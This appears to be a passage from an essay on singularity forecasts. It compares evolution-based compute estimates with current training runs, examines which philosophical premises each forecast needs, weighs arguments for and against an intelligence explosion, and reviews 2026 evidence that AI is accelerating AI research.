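In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate, known as the *evolution anchor*, for a forecast of when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) set out the calculation in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. About 10¹⁶ seconds have passed since the first neurons evolved. At any time there were about 10²¹ animals, whose brains performed on average about 10⁴ operations a second, roughly as many as a tiny worm's. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra treated this as a cautious upper estimate and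 gave it a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast.

*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* instead sets a ceiling based on energy, using the Landauer limit, the least energy physics allows for erasing one bit of information. Ahuja and Schmidt replace that limit with the much lower efficiency of a human body and get a ceiling of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations, slightly below Cotra's figure.

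### How today's training runs compare

According to Our World in Data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training computation of any AI model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Process | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain up to age 32, at 10¹⁵ a second | 10²⁴ |
| Training GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Evolution, energy ceiling (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
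| Evolution, Cotra's anchor | 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution, from Shulman and Bostrom's figures | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Cotra's anchor is about 100 trillion times the compute used in the GPT-6 Astra training run. The figure for that run is uncertain, and about half of notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate. But even the most speculative estimates in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* have a margin of about 31-fold either way, which is far too small to close the gap.

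The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to the research nonprofit Epoch AI. At that rate, a training run would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about 22 years. Epoch AI estimates that leading language models have grown faster, at about fivefold a year since 2020, which would reduce that to 20 years. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom thought a century of improving hardware would not be enough, but they assumed computers would take nearly seven years to become ten times as powerful. The computation used in training has grown tenfold about every 19 months, partly because companies have bought many more chips.

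Companies cannot keep doing that for 20 years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 processors, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. A run 100 trillion times as large would need about 10¹⁹ similar processors to finish in the same time. At 1,000 watts each, they would use more than 50,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Repeating evolution by brute force is therefore not feasible on anything like today's hardware.

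The computation needed would be even greater if intelligence was unlikely to evolve. If it evolves on only one planet in a billion, engineers would have to rerun the Earth's history about a billion times to expect one success, which would raise Cotra's figure to 10⁵⁰. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate that correcting for selection effects could multiply the computation needed by up to a million.

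### Where foresight helps

Engineers do not have to repeat evolution's inefficiencies. Natural selection favours intelligence only where the benefits outweigh drawbacks such as slower growth to maturity. Much selection has acted on other traits, such as those involved in the continuing contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. An engineer can select for intelligence alone, set tests of gradually increasing difficulty, and abandon a design that has stopped improving.

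Shulman and Bostrom think these savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and see no good way to tell which. Engineers could fail at one end of this range and succeed at the other. Savings of 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations to 10³⁶, still a billion times as many as GPT-6 Astra's training run used, while savings of 25 would reduce them to 10¹⁶, which a single modern processor can do in seconds.

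Modern AI training avoids one of evolution's main inefficiencies, its reliance on random changes. To train a neural network, a computer calculates how to change each of the network's adjustable numbers to reduce its errors, then adjusts billions of them at once. This is far more efficient than making random changes when engineers can measure the errors precisely. It helps less with abilities whose value becomes clear only after months or years, such as good judgement in running a research project.

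### Where evolution had the advantage

Evolution did not have to simulate its environment. Weather, food, predators and the laws of physics already existed, and billions of animals could share them at once. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counted the activity of brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment, which could add many orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt list one estimate of 10⁶⁰ operations for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules.

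Producing intelligence almost certainly does not require an accurate simulation of every molecule. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* suggested that AI systems might play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. If engineers used as much computation for the surroundings as for the brains, the total would only double. That would allow about 10,000 operations a second for each animal's surroundings, enough for a simple game but not for realistic physics. The main uncertainty is whether simple games would be enough. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that could produce intelligence and made little progress.

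Robots could learn in the real world instead of a simulation, but they would have to learn in real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important stages of evolution with robots might take millions of years.

Engineers now use text as a substitute that takes less computation. People have spent centuries recording what they learned from dealing with the world, and a language model can train on those records without repeating the experience. With this help, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and it has helped to solve long-standing open problems. Engineers needed about a hundred-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's anchor for this kind of reasoning.

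The comparison somewhat favors the engineers, because the training figure leaves out what it took to evolve the minds that wrote the text. A program that had to start from nothing, as evolution did, might need far more computation. But a forecast of AI depends on what engineers can do with everything available to them, including human writing.

Shulman and Bostrom noted in 2012 that anyone optimistic enough about AI programmers would not need the evolutionary argument. Existing machines are now better evidence than evolution that engineers can build systems capable of mathematics and programming. The argument is still useful for abilities that machines have yet to match, such as learning a language from as few words as a child hears. Evolution shows that a physical system can learn that way, but it does not show when engineers will build one.

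## Which singularity forecasts fail if one of the premises is false?

If one of the five premises were false, some singularity forecasts would fail and others would hardly change. In the table, "yes" means a forecast needs the whole premise, and "weak form" means a weaker version is enough.

| Forecast | Naturalism | Brain sufficiency | Computability | Substrate neutrality | Algorithmic evolution |
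|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Weak form | No | Weak form | Weak form | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Weak form | No | Weak form, in machines only | Weak form, in machines only | No |
| Conscious machines | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Survival by uploading | Yes | Weak form | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kurzweil's dated acceleration | Weak form | Weak form | Weak form | Weak form | Weak form |

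### Human-level AI without a copied brain

The forecast of human-level AI needs only a weak form of naturalism, in which intelligent behaviour does not depend on anything nonphysical that engineers could never imitate. Computability and substrate neutrality have to hold only for tasks, meaning that a silicon computer must be able to get the results that people get, even if it cannot compute what a brain does to reach them. The forecast can hold even if brain sufficiency is false, because engineers can give a program a body, tools and social contact. It can also hold if algorithmic evolution is false. That premise supports one argument for expecting AI, but trained programs would work just as well if a god had guided the evolution of human intelligence.

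The premises mattered more in 2010, when supporters had no capable machine as evidence and had to argue from brains or from evolution that one was possible. Chalmers wrote then that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat more than half. Machine learning has since produced capable machines, so the emulation and evolutionary arguments now matter mainly for abilities those machines still lack.

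Machine learning, unlike brain emulation, is also an extendible method, meaning that improving it yields more intelligent systems. A forecaster who starts from machine learning therefore needs fewer premises to predict human-level AI and can explain more clearly how AI could surpass that level.

Brain emulation may now come too late to contribute to a singularity. A 2026 assessment forecasts that it will arrive after human-level AI. The assessment estimates that one emulation with fairly realistic neurons would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors, mostly to hold the state of its connections in memory. Running 20,000 of them at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation might think up to five times as fast as a human, so the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same processors could run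 more than a thousand copies of a leading language model. Preparing the tissue, testing the method on mice and scanning a human brain would probably take a year or more, even if a superintelligent AI took over the research.

The cost estimate could be wrong by a large factor, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Even a cheaper emulation would have to compete with AI designed for the job, and a faithful copy would keep any inefficiencies of the brain. According to the assessment, emulations would be worth having only where someone needs a particular person or a human's values, and probably only if governments had paused other AI development. It now looks more likely that AI will speed up the development of emulation than that emulated brains will speed up the search for better AI, as Chalmers had suggested they could.

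### Conscious machines and uploads

The forecast that machines will be conscious requires substrate neutrality to hold for experience as well as behaviour. It also requires naturalism, since engineers could not arrange for experience that came from outside nature. It does not require physicalism, because a naturalistic dualist can also expect conscious machines, or computability, because integrated information theory allows for conscious hardware without conscious software. The forecast also doesn't depend on how consciousness evolved or whether human minds extend beyond the brain.

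Survival by uploading depends on four of the five premises, all except algorithmic evolution. If a person has a soul that no natural law governs, a scanner would not copy it. If microscopic details that nobody can copy shape what someone does, the upload would be a different person. If experience needs living tissue, the upload would have no experience. Brain sufficiency can hold in a weak form, because technicians could supply a standard body and perhaps a few notebooks. Uploading also needs a claim about personal identity that none of the five premises supplies. The success of machine learning has barely changed any of this, because a language model's ability to prove theorems is not evidence that a copy of a person would be that person.

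### Kurzweil's dates

According to Chalmers, Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of human-level AI by 2030 relies on estimates of when whole-brain emulation will be possible. Forecasts of this kind usually start with an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. Hutter reports that several methods give between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. The forecaster then extends the trend in computing power to find when a machine will match that capacity.

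A forecast that dates AI to when computers match the brain's capacity works only if human intelligence comes mostly from the brain, if the brain produces it by a kind of computation, and if silicon can do that computation. Each premise need only be roughly true. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an estimate of the brain's capacity that is ten times too low makes the date only about five years too early.

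Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns adds the claim that biology and technology are one evolutionary process that continues in new materials. The law requires evolution to work in different materials and to accelerate, but not to be mindless. Natural selection does not guarantee acceleration. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, Kurzweil will have been right about the date and the importance of computing power. That would be only weak evidence for his law, because the machines will have learned from human writing and not from a scanned brain.

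### Pearce's biological route

An intelligence explosion could happen in living brains instead of machines. The philosopher David Pearce, in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects one to begin with parents selecting embryos and later editing their children's genes. Progress would be slow because each round takes a human generation, and Pearce allows hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. If intelligence rose 10 per cent each generation and a generation lasted 25 years, a hundredfold increase would take about 1,200 years.

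Pearce's intelligence explosion requires adults to edit their own genes and use their improved minds to plan the next edit. In his example, extra copies of the NR2B gene help mice learn but also make them more sensitive to pain. A person who tried this might add a second gene variant that dulls pain, then deal with that variant's side effects. Software would predict the interactions among many edits before anyone tried them. Later generations might grow new neurons and enlarge their skulls to make room.

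Pearce rejects substrate neutrality. He suggests that quantum processes bind colours, edges and movements into a single experienced world, and that animals rely on this binding to perceive their surroundings and people to understand one another. In his view, digital computers will never have this unified experience, which would rule out uploading and confine digital AI to narrow, rule-following intelligence. He acknowledges that few researchers agree and that, by Tegmark's estimate, the quantum states would vanish far too quickly to be useful. Driverless taxis are further evidence against his view, since their ordinary computers track many moving objects at once in busy streets.

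Even if Pearce is wrong about quantum minds, his forecast shows that an intelligence explosion could happen even if computability and substrate neutrality were both false. Speed is a greater difficulty for this biological route. Hutter thinks physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity from drugs or genetic engineering, and Chalmers expects enhanced brains to be at best a first stage. Pearce himself says proper trials of radical enhancements would take decades. Engineers can test a new program in hours or days, so the biological route would probably come first only if machines could not do the necessary thinking.

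### What the premises leave out

All five premises could be true without any intelligence explosion. They support the claim that machines can match people, but an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Chalmers therefore adds the proportionality thesis, that the ability to design intelligent systems rises at least in proportion to intelligence.

He also describes how it could fail. Suppose that the first generation of machines gains 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Their intelligence compared with the starting level is then

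1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.214

The gains never stop, but together they raise the machines' performance by only about 21 per cent. The sum of the gains is 20 per cent, and the rest comes from compounding. The first five generations produce a gain of 20.6 per cent, so later generations add almost nothing. Gains that shrink more slowly give very different totals.

| Each gain as a share of the one before | Eventual intelligence compared with the start |
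|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 times |
| 90% | 2.65 times |
| 95% | 7 times |
| 98% | About 130 times |
| 100% | No limit |

The proportionality thesis therefore doesn't have to be exactly true. If each percentage gain is 98 per cent of the last, machines still reach a hundred times the starting level, though they take 144 generations instead of 49. At 95 per cent, they never reach even ten times that level.

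Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity, but he doubts that they will set in early. He expects a 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent. As an example, he says Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while most people design nothing comparable. Chalmers adds that a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

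The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that Turing is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. This cannot show that returns will hold up over dozens of generations. Thorstad also objects that using Turing as an example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little historical support.

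Intelligence also has no agreed unit, so the same progress can look explosive or steady depending on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1 to 100 becomes a rise from 0 to 2. In an example from Hutter, a perfect chess player scores 1 and a program improves from 0.9 to 0.99. Measured by 1/(1 − score), the program's intelligence rises from 10 to 100, and would reach infinity if the program became perfect. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which the change is small. Some tasks also have a ceiling, as in noughts and crosses, where nobody can improve on a strategy that never loses. Hutter doubts that people are close to a ceiling in general, but he cannot rule it out.

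### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He argues that this claim needs strong evidence because rapid growth so often slows down. For example, a well-known 1960 model of population growth implied that the number of people would become infinite in 2026.

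One reason growth might slow is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because companies put more labour and money into research. By 2014, each doubling took eighteen times as much research as in 1971.

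Those figures can also support the case for an explosion. Research increased eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. Human researchers did not become 14 per cent more productive each time, so companies had to hire more of them. If the product had done the research itself, and each doubling had made it more than 14 per cent better at research, the doublings would have come faster and faster. Diminishing returns on ideas therefore do not rule out an explosion, but they set a rate that self-improvement must exceed, and nobody knows what that rate is for AI.

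The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If engineers made nine tenths of a process instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Chip factories, power stations and mines take time to build, however clever their designers are. Thorstad adds that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and that heat and cost limit how many of them a chip can hold. These constraints make it less likely that rapid growth could continue through many generations, although people could still improve software on the chips they have.

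He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computation has brought roughly linear improvement. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. This is a good objection to forecasts that simply extend hardware trends. But chess ratings are logarithmic: an extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected score relative to the opponent's by ten. Linear growth in ratings therefore means exponential growth in the odds of winning, and it is unclear whether ratings or odds are the better measure of intelligence.

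Bostrom offers a different argument for an explosion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system by the system's resistance to improvement:

rate of improvement = effort / resistance

Suppose the system does the work itself, so effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance is inversely proportional to intelligence, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom uses the history of computer hardware to motivate the case of falling resistance. Thorstad answers that hardware became harder to improve, as the eighteenfold rise in research shows, and that better hardware did not make machines proportionately more intelligent. He is right about the history, but that history does not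 show how hard AI software will be to improve.

### How far AI now speeds up AI research

AI systems now do much of the work of developing their successors, so researchers no longer have to rely on analogies with chips and drugs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It adds that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that such a system is not inevitable.

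More code does not mean proportionately more research. Anthropic said the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, according to The Decoder. The median estimate in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees was that the model Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that such a claim is ambiguous. It could mean that the company would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but worked four hours for every hour they work now. Kwa (2026), of the research organisation METR, used the amount of code produced to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagree.

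The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimate that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. The researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and they tentatively attribute about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that attribution.

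A doubling of progress implies that AI speeds up researchers by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. AI has sped up only the algorithms, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and also computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied labour by about four to nine.
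3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, AI must be multiplying labour by perhaps ten to keep up the same pace.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speedup Anthropic's staff informally report. The result also means that AI is already overcoming some of the diminishing returns Thorstad describes. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

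How much research can speed up depends largely on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Under Cotra's square-root rule it always can, but with diminishing returns. Ten times the labour speeds up the search for algorithms 3.2 times, and ten thousand times the labour speeds it up 100 times. If a tenth of the work consists of experiments that nobody can speed up, as in Thorstad's example, ten times the labour gives a speedup of 5.3, but ten thousand times the labour still gives less than 10. Both rules are consistent with the speedups that researchers have seen so far, so the absence of a bottleneck today is weak evidence that there will be none later. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, similarly argues that the first atomic bomb would not have taken half as long if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast.

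METR's finding supports the proportionality thesis better than Turing's career does, because it concerns machines that help to design better machines. But it covers one company over about a year, and the thesis is about a long series of generations. The next few models will test the thesis further. If progress settles at about double its old pace, AI will still improve quickly, but without the runaway loop that Good described. If the pace keeps rising with each new model while computing power grows no faster than before, returns are not yet diminishing fast enough to stop an explosion.
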